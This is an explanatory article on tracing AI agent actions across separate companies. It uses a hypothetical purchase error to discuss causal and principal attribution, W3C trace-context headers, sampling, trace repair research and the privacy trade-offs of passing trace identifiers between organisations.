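# Tracing actions across independently operated AI systems

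## What tracing an action across organisations requires

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task in several steps, using tools or other systems. When it works only on its owner's computers, the owner can usually reconstruct what it did. But purchasing, booking and payment usually run through other companies' software, some of which is now an agent too. Each company keeps records of its own part, so tracing an action across organisations means joining those records into one account of what led to an outcome and on whose authority each party acted. The problem is older than AI, since food recalls and stock-market investigations also depend on matching records that separate companies keep.

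### An order through four companies

A hypothetical purchase shows why tracing an action across organisations is difficult. A purchasing manager tells the company's agent to buy 500 items at the supplier's list price, within a monthly spending limit of $15,000. The buyer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The agent sends an order for 500 items to the supplier's agent. The supplier rents its stock software from a third company, so the supplier's agent calls that company's stock tool to reserve the items.

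A week earlier, the stock company changed the tool's unit of count from single items to cartons of 12. The tool reserves 500 cartons (6,000 items) and returns a confirmation with a total of $12,000. The supplier's agent commits to the order and passes the total to a fourth company's payment service. The payment service charges the buyer $12,000 instead of the $1,000 it should have paid for 500 items at the list price of $2 each.

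Each company then opens its own log.

| Company | Its reference | Entries in its log |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | P-118 | Ordered 500; received confirmation of 500; paid $12,000 |
| Supplier | S-2207 | Received order for 500; requested 500 from stock tool; received "500 reserved, total $12,000"; confirmed order; requested payment |
| Stock company | 90417 | Received request for 500 from supplier's account; unit: carton; reserved 500 |
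| Payment company | C-63 | Received request for $12,000 from supplier; buyer's ceiling not exceeded; charged buyer |

Each of these logs is a complete record of what the company received, did and sent, but none is enough to explain the error. The buyer's log shows a correct order and an unexplained charge. The supplier's shows 500 in both its outgoing and incoming messages. The stock company's shows a large, valid reservation and no sign that anyone wanted single items, and the payment company's shows a routine charge. The mistake only becomes visible when someone compares the buyer's order with the stock company's unit of count, and those two companies have never dealt with each other.

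*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, calls this kind of mismatch "semantic divergence". It occurs when two organisations use the same field name, status flag or unit to mean different things. A fixed message format does not prevent it, because "Quantity: 500" passes every format check on both sides even if they assume different units.

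### Cause and authority

After the delivery, an investigator has to establish which step caused 6,000 items to ship and which principal authorised the shipment. Reid and colleagues call the first task causal attribution and the second principal attribution, and the answers can lie with different parties. The stock company's change of unit looks like the decisive cause, but the stock company hardly matters to the question of authority. The relevant facts there are that the manager's ceiling allowed a $12,000 purchase and that the manager's instruction, for 500 items, did not.

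Sometimes the only dispute is whether an agent had the authority to act. In one example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, the responsible manager realises the figure should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent, which checked its limit only once, at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. Even a perfect transcript of the negotiation would show nothing wrong. Settling the dispute requires the record of when the limit changed, which is in the buyer's own access-management system.

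Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which the search for a cause fails. The record may be incomplete or fragmented, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They treat the first two as problems that better record-keeping would solve, which seems too optimistic. Even with all four logs, people could still argue over whether the fault lay in changing the unit or in failing to check it, and more log entries would not settle the disagreement.

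The failures they list for authority are more mundane. Several people may share one account, an agent may serve several principals without anyone logging which one each task was for, or the organisation may never have tied the agent's identity to an accountable owner. They say mature standards already exist to close these gaps within a single organisation.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, go further and try to make responsibility computable. Provenance is a record of what produced a thing, from which inputs, and who was responsible. They argue that no current agent framework produces enough of it to assign responsibility when harm comes from a combination of parts that no single party designed. They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as a difference between two probabilities:

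κ = Pr(harm, given the run as it happened) − Pr(harm, given the same run with that party's relevant decisions neutralised)

In the order example, the error disappears without the stock company's change of unit, so the stock company's κ is close to 1. The error also disappears if a checked commitment replaces the supplier's unchecked one, so the supplier's κ is close to 1 too. Both actions were necessary for the error, and κ alone does not determine how to divide the blame between the two organisations.

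Hu and colleagues therefore add a second quantity for what each party knew or should reasonably have known. A party bears responsibility in proportion to its κ, and only for harms it could have foreseen. Any remaining responsibility falls on institutions that could have closed the gap and did not. For the order, foreseeability depends on whether the stock company announced the new unit and whether anyone at the supplier should have read the notice. Neither fact would appear in a record of the order. Hu and colleagues concede that nobody observes κ directly. Investigators would have to approximate it, for instance by replaying the run with one component changed. A faithful replay of the order would need all four companies to cooperate.

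### Logs, spans and traces

Software engineers already have terms for the causal half of the problem. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, defines a log as a timestamped message that a piece of software emits. (People also use "log" for the whole file of messages.) Logs on their own usually lack context such as where a call came from, which is also missing from the stock company's entry.

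A span records one operation, with its own identifier and the identifier of the operation that called it. A trace is the set of spans belonging to one originating request, linked so that an investigator can rebuild the sequence of steps and see which step called which. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* treats a trace as a graph whose links run from parent span to child. The root span would record the buyer's agent placing the order. Its child would record the supplier's handling of the order, and the stock reservation and the charge would be children of the supplier's span. An investigator could start at the $12,000 charge, go up to the supplier's span, and then go down to the reservation in cartons.

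Building the graph requires the receiver of a request to know which span the request came from. The sender therefore attaches trace context, the identifiers that let the receiver link its records to the sender's. The W3C, which sets web standards, has standardised the headers that carry these identifiers.

Trace context is hardest to preserve at a trust boundary, where a request passes from systems controlled by one organisation to those controlled by another. The order crosses three: from buyer to supplier, from supplier to stock company, and from supplier to payment company. Two protocols increasingly carry such requests. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes Agent2Agent (A2A) as an open standard that agents use to discover one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources,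 and its developer kits passed 400 million downloads a month this year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In the example, the buyer's agent could reach the supplier's over A2A, and the supplier's agent could call the stock tool over MCP.

It is harder to say how common such chains are today. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, reports that the protocol is in production use in supply chains and financial services. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, found that companies mostly kept their outward-facing agents under tight control. The closest real case they cite to the order is Walmart's use of agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate on the suppliers' side. Both accounts can be true, because a protocol can be widely used while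 few agents make deals with other companies' agents.

### Four conditions for a joined record

Joining the four companies' records requires that someone recorded the event and that the record survives. A shared identifier must also link that record to the others, and someone must be allowed to see them all.

Recording takes more than switching on a log. The most important event, the change of unit, happened a week before the order and was not part of any request. In the example, it was recorded only because the stock company's software writes the unit into every entry. On the supplier's side, it would have been useful to record how its agent interpreted the reply. Reid and colleagues suggest logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. An entry reading "500 reserved, taken as single items" would have exposed the mismatch as soon as anyone compared it with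 the stock company's entry.

Whether a record survives depends on each company's deletion schedule. If the stock company keeps its call logs for 30 days and the buyer disputes the charge on day 45, the decisive record is gone, even if everyone acted in good faith. A record can also survive in altered form, and the company that would have to pay for a mistake often controls the evidence of it. Tamper-evident logs help because anyone who holds an earlier summary of the log can detect a changed or missing entry.

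A shared identifier is a value that appears in two parties' records and lets someone match them. The example has none, because each company assigns the transaction its own number and doesn't share it. An investigator can match records by time and amount when there are few orders, but a supplier that takes thousands of orders a day will have many for 500. The companies don't all need to record the same number. If the supplier's log held P-118 and 90417 next to its own S-2207, an investigator could use it to link the buyer's record to the stock company's. The whole account would then depend on the supplier's record, and the supplier may be the party under suspicion.

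Tracing an action also requires permission to read the records, and this is the condition that engineering helps with least. The buyer has no contract with the stock company and may not know that it exists. The stock company's logs also contain information about other customers, and the supplier may not want a buyer to learn its stock levels. Even perfectly linked records can't be read together until a contract, a regulator or a court gives access to them.

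### The broken attribution chain

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, as sellers on an online marketplace do. In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties over public infrastructure with no central authority.

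Reid and colleagues consider both kinds of attribution tractable when one organisation is in charge. That organisation logs the full chain of execution, gives every running agent its own identifier and ties each identifier to a named owner. The "broken attribution chain" appears at the federated tier, where agents from different organisations interact. Each organisation's logs, identity systems and monitoring stop at its own boundary, so nobody can join the records across organisations.

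Reid and colleagues propose a shared audit system with three parts. A common identity layer lets any counterparty check which principal stands behind an agent. Each participant signs a record of what its own agents did, using a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a key can produce and anyone can verify. Together, these signed records form a common log that participants can check for tampering. Reid and colleagues note that a signature proves only that the participant committed itself to the record, not that the action happened. Signatures would still help with the order, because the stock company could not sign an entry for 500 cartons and later produce one for 500 items.

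The remedy does not fully fit the order example. An identity layer establishes who acted, but an investigator also needs to know which request the action belonged to. If one supplier agent makes a thousand stock calls a day, its verified identity appears on all of them. Identifiers for individual running copies of an agent, which Reid and colleagues recommend for singular governance, would narrow the search if each copy handled one order. Participants also sign only for their agents' actions, and the stock and payment companies in the example run services that agents call, not agents. Read literally, the scheme would leave out the only log that contains the word "carton". The remedy's three parts also do not settle who may read the joined log.

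In open environments, even the identity layer may be unreliable. No party has the authority to issue identities to every agent, commercial platforms have no incentive to vouch for agents they do not control, and an agent that has misbehaved can return under a new name. If the supplier's agent had picked its stock tool from a public directory, part of the order would have fallen into this tier, even if the buyer and supplier had a careful agreement.

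All of this is an analytical framework. Reid and colleagues prescribe no particular controls and report no trial of the audit system in a working deployment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned the work, also describes it as a conceptual framework and catalogue on its summary page, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). For the shared log, Reid and colleagues cite AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that discusses such logs between different principals inside one organisation, and they judge that the idea will also apply across several organisations.

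## How trace headers follow a request inside one company

Inside a large company, a single request usually passes through many microservices, small programs that each do one job and call each other over the network. Distributed tracing is the standard method for following a request through them.

Suppose that the supplier in the order example handles each order with four programs. Its agent receives the order and calls an order service, which calls a reservation service, which calls a gateway. The gateway is the program that contacts the stock company. Tracing an order through them works like this:

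1. The agent generates a random trace identifier and opens a span for its own work, with a span identifier.
2. It calls the order service and puts both identifiers in the request's headers, the lines of information that travel ahead of a web message's content.
3. The order service opens its own span under the same trace identifier and records the agent's span as the parent. When it calls the reservation service, it sends on the trace identifier with its own span identifier.
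4. The reservation service and the gateway do the same in turn.
5. Each program separately reports its finished span to a collector.
6. The collector groups the spans by trace identifier and attaches each one to its parent, which rebuilds the tree.

None of the four programs needs a record of the whole route, so the headers stay short. But the tree is correct only if every program in the chain passes on the identifiers.

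*CrossTrace* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the industrial use of this method back to Dapper, a system that Google described in a 2010 technical report. Several open-source projects followed, and in 2019 two of them merged to form OpenTelemetry, which is now the de facto standard. Developers can call its libraries from their own code, or they can use its versions of common web frameworks, which have the tracing code built in and can produce spans without further work.

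### The traceparent header, field by field

Tracing tools originally used their own header formats, which caused problems wherever a request passed between two tools. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines two common headers, traceparent and tracestate. A traceparent header has a value like this:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Value here | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
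| version | 00 | 1 byte | Which version of the format this is |
| trace-id | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | 16 bytes | The whole trace |
| parent-id | b7ad6b7169203331 | 8 bytes | The caller's span |
| trace-flags | 01 | 1 byte | Whether the caller may have recorded its part |

Each byte takes two hexadecimal digits. An all-zero identifier is invalid, and a program that receives an invalid header starts a new trace.

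The second header, tracestate, can carry data specific to individual tracing products. W3C's example uses two invented vendors, Congo and Rojo. Its values fit the order's three internal hops if the supplier's agent and reservation service use Congo and its order service uses Rojo. The version, trace-id and flags stay the same throughout.

| Request | parent-id in traceparent | tracestate |
|---|---|---|
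| Agent to order service | b7ad6b7169203331 | congo=t61rcWkgMzE |
| Order service to reservation service | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | rojo=00f067aa0ba902b7,congo=t61rcWkgMzE |
| Reservation service to gateway | b9c7c989f97918e1 | congo=ucfJifl5GOE,rojo=00f067aa0ba902b7 |

Every program replaces the parent-id with the identifier of its own span. In tracestate, the vendor that handled the latest step puts its entry on the left. Each vendor may have only one entry, so on the third hop Congo's new value replaces its old one, and the header doesn't record the whole route. The order service's span may be in Rojo's database, where Congo can't see it, but when the request reaches the reservation service, Congo's earlier entry still shows where the request left Congo's records.

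A tracestate header can have up to 32 entries, and W3C asks vendors to pass on at least 512 characters of it. Neither tracestate nor traceparent describes what the request was for or who authorised it, and W3C forbids putting personal information in them.

### Lost spans and lost headers

If the order service's span never reaches the collector, the reservation service's span still has the right trace-id, but its parent-id matches no span in the trace. An investigator can see that a step is missing and roughly where it belongs. If the gateway's span is missing instead, no other span refers to it, so the trace may look complete. *Bridges as a First-Class Citizen for Distributed Tracing*, a project of DOCC Lab at Tufts University, warns that such gaps often go undetected because nothing marks them.

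Losing the header does more damage. If the order service calls the reservation service without passing on traceparent, the reservation service generates a new trace-id. The order still goes through, but the collector builds two traces that both look normal, and no value connects them.

### Sampling

Many gaps in traces are deliberate, because most large companies trace only a sample of requests to limit how much data they store. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) reports that Meta's stored traces take up 13.1 petabytes, even though Meta samples requests and deletes the traces after 30 days.

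The simplest method is head sampling, in which a service decides at the start of a request whether to trace it. The last bit of the trace-flags field carries that decision to later services. A value of 01 means the caller may have recorded the request, and 00 means it didn't. W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, since a caller could have a bug or abuse the flag, and a busy service may be unable to record as much as its caller. For one group of advertising requests, Meta's sampling rate was 0.01%. At that rate, the chance that the supplier had traced the disputed order would be one in 10,000.

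*ChainScope* (Hong, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) compares head sampling with two alternatives. Tail sampling keeps the traces that look abnormal after the request has finished, but the company still has to collect data on every request. Retroactive sampling, which *The Benefit of Hindsight* introduced, keeps all the data on the machines that produced it and fetches it only when software detects a symptom. It is designed for problems whose effects appear soon after their causes.

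The order would probably escape both, because every service answered promptly and reported success. The first sign of a problem was the delivery of 6,000 items. *Tracezip* (2025) compresses spans instead of discarding more of them, because it is hard to know in advance which traces will matter. A supplier could also exempt orders from sampling altogether, since purchases are much rarer than page views, but it would have to do so before the dispute.

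Sampling can also break up a trace when services decide separately what to record. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) suggests that a service that doesn't record its own span should pass on the identifier of the nearest recorded ancestor, so the next recorded span has a parent that the collector can find.

### How complete traces are in practice

Meta had about 18,500 active services on 21 December 2022. Huye and colleagues analysed 6.5 million traces from that day, about 0.5% of those Meta collected. The traces came from three sampling profiles, which are sets of rules for choosing requests to trace. One profile covered managing advertisements, another covered the work that follows when a user opens the notifications tab, and the third covered a service that ranks items such as posts in a feed.

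Many branches of these traces ended early because some services had reached a cap on trace data, some records went missing, and some services had no tracing code. Meta's system can partly detect these early endings because the caller's record shows that it sent a message. The system then adds a placeholder for the recipient, sometimes without a name.

In the ranking profile, 80% of the call paths that reached depth 3 ended in placeholders, and the researchers couldn't identify any of these as databases. A database is usually the last stop on a path, so a placeholder for one hides little. Most ranking traces never got as far as these gaps, though, because the average trace was only 2.3 levels deep, counting the first service as depth 1. The traces also started partway through their requests, because the profile didn't record the services that call the ranking service.

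Meta's percentages reflect its own sampling rules and wouldn't apply to the supplier. But deep branches were the most likely to end early, and in the order example the supplier's gateway, which is its link to the decisive record, is at depth 4.

A service missing from the trace can also make its caller look responsible for a delay. Hong and colleagues deliberately slowed two services in a test application and used several tracing tools to look for the cause. One was Jaeger, an established tool that relies on code inside each program. Jaeger had no library for the language of one of the slowed services, so that service produced no spans and its delay appeared to belong to the service that called it.

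Dang, Wang and colleagues, who work at TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, report more recent figures in *Backstitch* (2026). In July 2025, 673 of the 1,133 services they checked on a large video platform had at least one point where a request continued without its context. This typically happens when one part of a program queues a task for another part to pick up later, and the task's content goes through the queue without the trace identifiers. Ordinary software tests miss the fault because the task still succeeds.

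But a call can lack a parent even when nothing has gone wrong. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 such calls and found that only 15.6% had lost the context of a user's request. More than half were either calls that no user request had triggered, such as scheduled clean-up jobs, or calls that developers had detached on purpose. Some work has several parents. If the supplier combined orders from five customers into one stock reservation, all five would have caused it, but traceparent has room for only one parent. Copying the context of whichever order came first would produce a trace that looked complete but wrongly attributed the reservation to that order alone.

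Their repair system, Backstitch, uses an AI coding agent. It first replays requests to a test copy of the service to see whether the parentless call appears only when requests arrive. If so, the agent searches backwards through the source code for where the context disappeared and proposes a fix. The system tests the fix with the same requests, and the code's owners decide whether to accept it. Between April and August 2026, the share of monitored calls with a break that needed fixing fell from 20.12% to 8.55%. Weighted by traffic, it fell from 6.90% to 1.87%.

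The improvement was large, but it required a company that could read and change all of the code involved. About one in twelve kinds of call still had a break in the trace afterward.

### Repairing Alibaba's traces

Records with some redundancy can be repaired afterwards. *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets* (Huye, Liu and Sambasivan, 2024) checks for errors in two large sets of traces that Alibaba published from its own microservices. Almost every trace in the 2021 set had at least one error, though often only a missing duplicate that didn't affect the shape of the tree. More seriously, 35% of the traces lacked every record of at least one call in the middle of a path.

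Alibaba's format makes some of these gaps repairable because each call's identifier contains its whole path. Call 0.2.1.1 must come from call 0.2.1, which must come from 0.2. If the records of 0.2.1 are missing, the researchers' tool, Casper, can restore the call. It can often identify the services involved too, because the parent call shows which service made the missing call and the child call shows which service received it. A traceparent header identifies only the immediate parent, so it doesn't allow this repair.

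Casper's repairs raised the share of 2021 traces with a complete structure from 58.32% to 83.82%. For the 2022 traces, which had fewer errors to begin with, the share rose from 86.42% to 98.6%.

Casper can't always fix traces in which some services gave the same identifier to several calls. If one service calls another twice under one identifier, and the second service then makes a further call, the data doesn't show which of the two calls led to it, so Casper deletes the branch. Casper also can't detect calls missing from the end of a path, so a trace that counts as complete may lack its last steps.

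Discarding the damaged traces, though simpler than repairing them, would skew the data toward shorter traces. In the 2021 data, the traces that needed no structural repair contained an average of 12 service calls, compared with 33 across all traces after Casper's repairs. Longer chains have more places to break, and they are also the ones an investigator is most likely to need help with.

### Inferring missing links from timing

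When no identifier survives, the remaining evidence is mostly timing. Suppose the reservation service receives two orders, at 0 and 1 milliseconds, and calls the gateway at 3 and 4 milliseconds. Either order could have caused either call. If the service usually takes about 3 milliseconds to call the gateway, the first order probably caused the first call, and the second order the second call.

*TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. It uses the times at which each service receives and sends messages, which a company can observe from outside the program, and a call graph, which shows which services each service calls and in what order. The algorithm first rules out impossible matches, such as matching a call to a request that arrived after the call began. It then estimates the usual delays, picks the set of matches that fits them best, and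 uses those matches to improve its estimates.

TraceWeaver rebuilt 93% of traces correctly on test applications, against 70% for the best alternative. Its accuracy on Alibaba's production data ranged from 80% to 99%. Alibaba had kept only 0.5% of its traces, which left the requests so far apart in time that matching was easy, so Ashok and colleagues moved them closer together to simulate a heavy load. Accuracy fell as the simulated load increased.

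CrossTrace, Phan and colleagues' system, uses timing to match calls only inside a service. Between services, it sends span identifiers in the headers of network packets, below the level of the web request. With 250 to 500 requests in progress at once, it matched 98% of calls correctly. Above 1,000, accuracy was about 90% for one service and 88% for another. In most of the errors, a wrong match fitted the usual delays better than the right one, and the researchers doubt that timing alone can do much better.

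Other kinds of inference can fail more abruptly. The tool DeepFlow links messages using network data and the thread (the strand of a program's work) that handled them. In a heavy-load test by Hong and colleagues, it rebuilt only 21% of traces, though it did much better with fewer requests. Their own system, ChainScope, rebuilt every trace in the same test by writing a trace identifier into the network packets, but it needs software on every server involved.

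A method that is right nine times out of ten is very useful to an engineer looking for a slow service, because the errors matter little across thousands of requests. It is much weaker evidence about one disputed $12,000 charge, especially if the supplier was handling many orders at that moment.

Inference also repairs only the record of a request. A request's context can include the customer's identity, a deadline or a policy label, and Dang and colleagues point out that services need these while the work is running. If the supplier's queue dropped a label stating the buyer's approved limit, the gateway would reserve the stock without checking that limit, even if someone later worked out which order the reservation belonged to.

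## What happens to trace headers between companies

The supplier's engineers can make all four of their own programs pass on traceparent, but the stock company decides what to do with a header from outside. The trace can end there, or one step earlier if the supplier removes the header before sending the request.

Suppose the buyer's agent starts the trace this time, with a trace-id beginning 0af7. The supplier continues the trace, and its gateway sends that trace-id to the stock company with the request for 500.

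### What a receiving company can do

The stock company can continue the trace by keeping the trace-id and recording the gateway's span as the parent of its own. The log entry containing the word "carton" can then include the trace-id 0af7, which is also in the buyer's record of the order.

The stock company's software can instead restart the trace. W3C describes this as a measure for services that act as the front gate to a secure network. The software generates a new trace-id (5c1e, say), a new parent-id and new flags. It normally clears tracestate too, because its entries usually belong with the old trace-id. Nothing in the stock company's entry then refers to the buyer's trace.

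The stock company can restart the trace and still keep the connection by recording 0af7 once, next to 5c1e. Some tracing tools store this as a span link, a reference from one span to a span in another trace. Datadog's *trace context propagation* describes software that does something similar. When a request arrives with several valid trace contexts, the software continues the first and turns the others into span links.

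W3C also describes a restart that a company later reverses. The front gate gives the request a new identifier for use inside the secure network, and another program restores the old one when the request leaves. If the supplier did this, its internal identifiers would stay private and the stock company would still receive 0af7. W3C wants this to remain an exception because it requires careful coding.

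The last option is to discard the header, usually at a firewall. The application behind the firewall then starts a new trace, as if the caller had sent no header. Its records look the same as after a restart, but it can't record a link to the old trace because it never receives the old identifier.

### What a sending company can do

The supplier has similar choices before it sends the request. It can send traceparent and withhold tracestate, which W3C recommends unless the supplier is sure that tracestate holds nothing confidential. An investigator loses little, because the trace-id is in traceparent.

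It can also strip both headers. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* suggests considering this for requests to external endpoints. The changes W3C permits don't include removing traceparent, but nobody enforces the rule.

Finally, the supplier can replace the original trace-id with a new one that it uses only for the stock company, and record both in its own log. W3C allows a service to restart traces on requests it sends as well as those it receives.

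These choices determine whether an investigator can use identifiers to match the stock company's entry to the buyer's order. Where the answer below is "no", the investigator can use only details such as time and amount.

| Choice between supplier and stock company | Identifier in the stock company's entry | Joinable to the buyer's order? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier sends the header; stock company continues the trace | 0af7 | Yes, directly |
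| Stock company restarts the trace and keeps a link | 5c1e, linked to 0af7 | Yes, through the stock company's link |
| Stock company restarts the trace without a link | 5c1e | No |
| Stock company's firewall discards the header | 5c1e | No |
| Supplier strips the header | 5c1e | No |
| Supplier sends a substitute and records the pair; stock company continues it | e83b | Yes, through the supplier's record |

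When every company continues the trace, the buyer and the stock company hold the same identifier, so an investigator can match their records without relying on the supplier, which matters if the supplier is under suspicion. If the supplier substitutes a different identifier, it holds the only link between those records.

The table also applies only if the supplier continued the buyer's trace. If the supplier had restarted it without a link, the stock company's entry would lead back only as far as the supplier, even if the stock company handled the header correctly. One unlinked restart anywhere on the route separates the two records, and the other companies can't repair it.

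### Why companies cut traces

One of the risks W3C lists in accepting or sending these headers is that a company further down the route can link requests the caller would prefer to keep separate. Suppose the buyer's agent asks two rival suppliers for quotes within one trace, and both suppliers check availability with the same stock company. The stock company sees the same trace-id on both requests and can infer that both were made for the same buyer. If one request names the buyer, the stock company also knows who is behind the other.

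The headers can also reveal details of the sender's internal systems. A tracestate entry may show which version of a monitoring product the caller runs, which could help an attacker. *RESTCONF Extension to Support Trace Context Headers* (Gagliano, Larsson and Lindblad, 2024) proposed using the headers with RESTCONF, a protocol for configuring network equipment. It warned that outsiders could use them to infer a map of the network, since making requests easier to follow was "the whole point with these headers". The current draft, IETF's *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2026), keeps the warning and requires both sides to authenticate themselves.

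Callers can also forge identifiers, since anyone can write any trace-id into a header. If a caller put the same trace-id on thousands of unrelated requests, the receiver's collector would merge them into one useless trace. A matching trace-id therefore gives an investigator a good lead but is weak proof that two requests are related, because a dishonest agent could copy 0af7 onto a request that had nothing to do with the buyer's order.

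The last risk is that a hostile caller can set the sampled flag on every request. If a public service records every request that arrives with the flag set, the caller could overload it or run up its bill with a tracing provider.

W3C prefers that companies manage these risks without restarting every trace. It suggests that they limit how much they record and treat authenticated callers differently from anonymous ones. This would suit the stock company, which knows the supplier as a paying customer and could continue the supplier's traces while restarting everyone else's. Authentication protects the buyer in the two-quote example much less, because the company that correlates the buyer's requests is a legitimate business partner.

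### The dispute over privacy

W3C describes the correlation risk, then calls the privacy concerns about traceparent "theoretical rather than practical". It says services may restart traces to eliminate the risks, but asks tracing vendors to keep restarts to a minimum.

Nick Doty (2020) objected to that sentence a week after the standard became a W3C Recommendation, in a review that followed up an earlier discussion in W3C's Privacy Interest Group. Doty called it "incorrect and unhelpful" because the risks described just before it seemed entirely feasible and the standard set requirements to reduce them. Doty also found that the rules for tracestate conflicted. One allowed vendors that were "extremely sensitive" about personal information to remove unknown entries, but the next was not to alter the field. Doty asked how a vendor could tell whether it was sensitive enough to qualify.

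Doty is right about requests between companies. In the example of the two quotes, the stock company would only need to search its own logs. W3C's sentence is easier to defend inside one company, where the header's purpose is to correlate requests.

The sentence was still there in W3C's 2021 edition, along with a spelling mistake that Doty had pointed out. W3C did later change the working group's instructions. Its *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2023) requires the next revision to reduce the privacy risks of trace context, including fingerprinting (recognising a user or device by its technical traits). W3C expects the solution to involve asking users for consent. This mostly concerns web browsers, since the group also planned to let web pages read trace context from a server's response. A buyer's agent contacting a supplier has no user at a screen to ask for consent.

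That revision, Trace Context Level 2, reached W3C's Candidate Recommendation stage in 2023. The group described it as a "minor incremental update", and its main addition is a flag showing that part of the trace-id is random. The draft still allows restarts. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) repeats the requirement to reduce the privacy risks.

### Default settings at public endpoints

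Most companies keep their tracing software's default settings. Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* explains that OpenTelemetry-compliant libraries enable trace context by default. They also enable baggage, another header that can carry any data a developer chooses. A company that keeps these defaults will therefore tend to continue traces started by outsiders and send its own identifiers outside the company.

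For public services, OpenTelemetry tells developers to consider ignoring or cleaning up context from untrusted sources, and Splunk recommends dropping the headers at the firewall if they come from outside the trust boundary. Honeycomb's *Trace Propagation and Public API Endpoints in .NET* shows how to ignore all incoming trace headers and describes this as fine for a service with only public endpoints. If the stock company followed any of this advice literally, its entry could no longer be joined to the buyer's order.

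Elastic's *trace context propagation* describes a more selective setting. Elastic's monitoring software continues incoming traces by default, but a company can set it to restart only those from callers that don't use Elastic. The purpose is to avoid broken traces, not to stop attackers. Those callers' spans go to a different database, so a continued trace has a parent that the receiver can't find. According to Elastic, OpenTelemetry has no equivalent setting, so its users have to strip the headers at a proxy.

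Large cloud providers backed the header for a different purpose. Google's *W3C Trace Context Specification* (2019) explains that developers needed to follow requests through components they didn't control, such as managed services and load balancers. The provider is carrying its own customer's request, under a contract, and both want the trace to continue. But when the working group discussed how much tracestate data everyone should have to pass on, cloud vendors found the larger limits too expensive, and W3C recommended an amount instead of requiring one.

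### Sampling across four companies

A shared trace-id helps only if the companies recorded the same order. Suppose each of the four keeps 1% of traces and chooses them independently. The chance that all four kept the disputed order is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. The buyer's and stock company's records would be enough to expose the carton error, but both would exist for only one order in 10,000. For about 96% of orders, none of the companies would keep a trace.

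If the other three companies honour the buyer's sampled flag, all four keep the same 1% of traces, and one order in 100 has a complete trace. W3C gives the example of a rented software service that records whatever requests its customer has marked, so that the customer can troubleshoot them. A buyer could mark every order, but the other companies would then pay to record traces they hadn't chosen to keep. They might agree to this for a known customer, up to a fixed number of requests.

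The new flag in Level 2 lets all four companies keep the same traces without following the caller's choice. When the flag is set, at least the last seven bytes of the trace-id are random. Each company can read those bytes as a number and keep the trace if the number falls in the lowest 1% of the possible range.

This works even if the companies keep different shares of traces. With rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, the lowest 1% of identifiers falls within every company's range, so a whole trace survives for one order in 100. If each company chose independently at those rates, a whole trace would survive for one order in a million. A dishonest caller could still pick identifiers that every company will record.

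Restarting a trace breaks this coordination because the stock company generates a new random trace-id. Its choice of whether to keep the trace then no longer depends on the buyer's, unless it copies the old flag. A span link is also lost if the company discards the span that contains it. A company that restarts traces could preserve the connection by writing both identifiers to its ordinary order log, where it keeps every entry.

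### X-Trace, an early design for many organisations

Trace headers carry an identifier from one company to another, but they provide no way to ask for the other company's records. *X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) proposed a tracing system that did, three years before Google described Dapper. The system was designed for requests that cross several administrative domains, meaning networks or services under separate control. Fonseca and colleagues assumed that the operators of these domains wouldn't want to show each other everything.

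In X-Trace, whoever starts a task attaches a task identifier to the request. They can also attach a destination, the address of a server where they want to receive reports. Every program and network device on the route copies this information into the requests it makes as a result, and adds identifiers for its own operation and the parent operation.

X-Trace distinguishes two kinds of step. A "next" step leads from one program to another at the same level, and a "down" step leads from a program to the network connection that carries its message. The finished tree can therefore include the network connections that carried a web request as well as the programs that handled it.

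Each device also writes a report of what it did, with the time and the task identifier. The reports travel separately from the request, so they can survive if the request fails. Each domain keeps its own reports and decides how to respond to the destination address. It could send the reports there directly, but Fonseca and colleagues suggest sending a web address where the requester can log in and see as much detail as the domain's policy allows.

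Applied to the order, the design would work like this:

1. The buyer's agent attaches a task identifier and the address of the buyer's report server.
2. The supplier, the stock company and the payment company store their own reports, and each sends the server a pointer.
3. After the delivery, the buyer logs in at each of the three addresses.
4. The stock company checks who is asking and shows the entry for 500 cartons, without its stock levels or its other customers' orders.
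5. The buyer's software builds the tree from the reports.

The buyer would learn from the pointer that the stock company exists and where to ask for its records, neither of which a trace-id provides. But the supplier would have to leave the destination in the request, and might prefer to remove it to keep its own suppliers secret. The stock company could also adopt a policy of showing outsiders nothing.

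Fonseca and colleagues didn't test this exchange between organisations. Their three deployments each ran inside one domain: a web request with its address lookups, a photo-sharing site with about 200 visitors a day, and a small experimental network. They located all six faults they introduced into the photo site and the network. In a separate test, a web server could handle 15% fewer requests with reporting on.

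Visitors to the photo site could report a problem through a form, and the software attached the complaint to the trace of their request. Fonseca and colleagues valued this for faults that look normal to the website, such as an out-of-date page. The feature would have been useful for the order because the carton error is also a fault of this kind.

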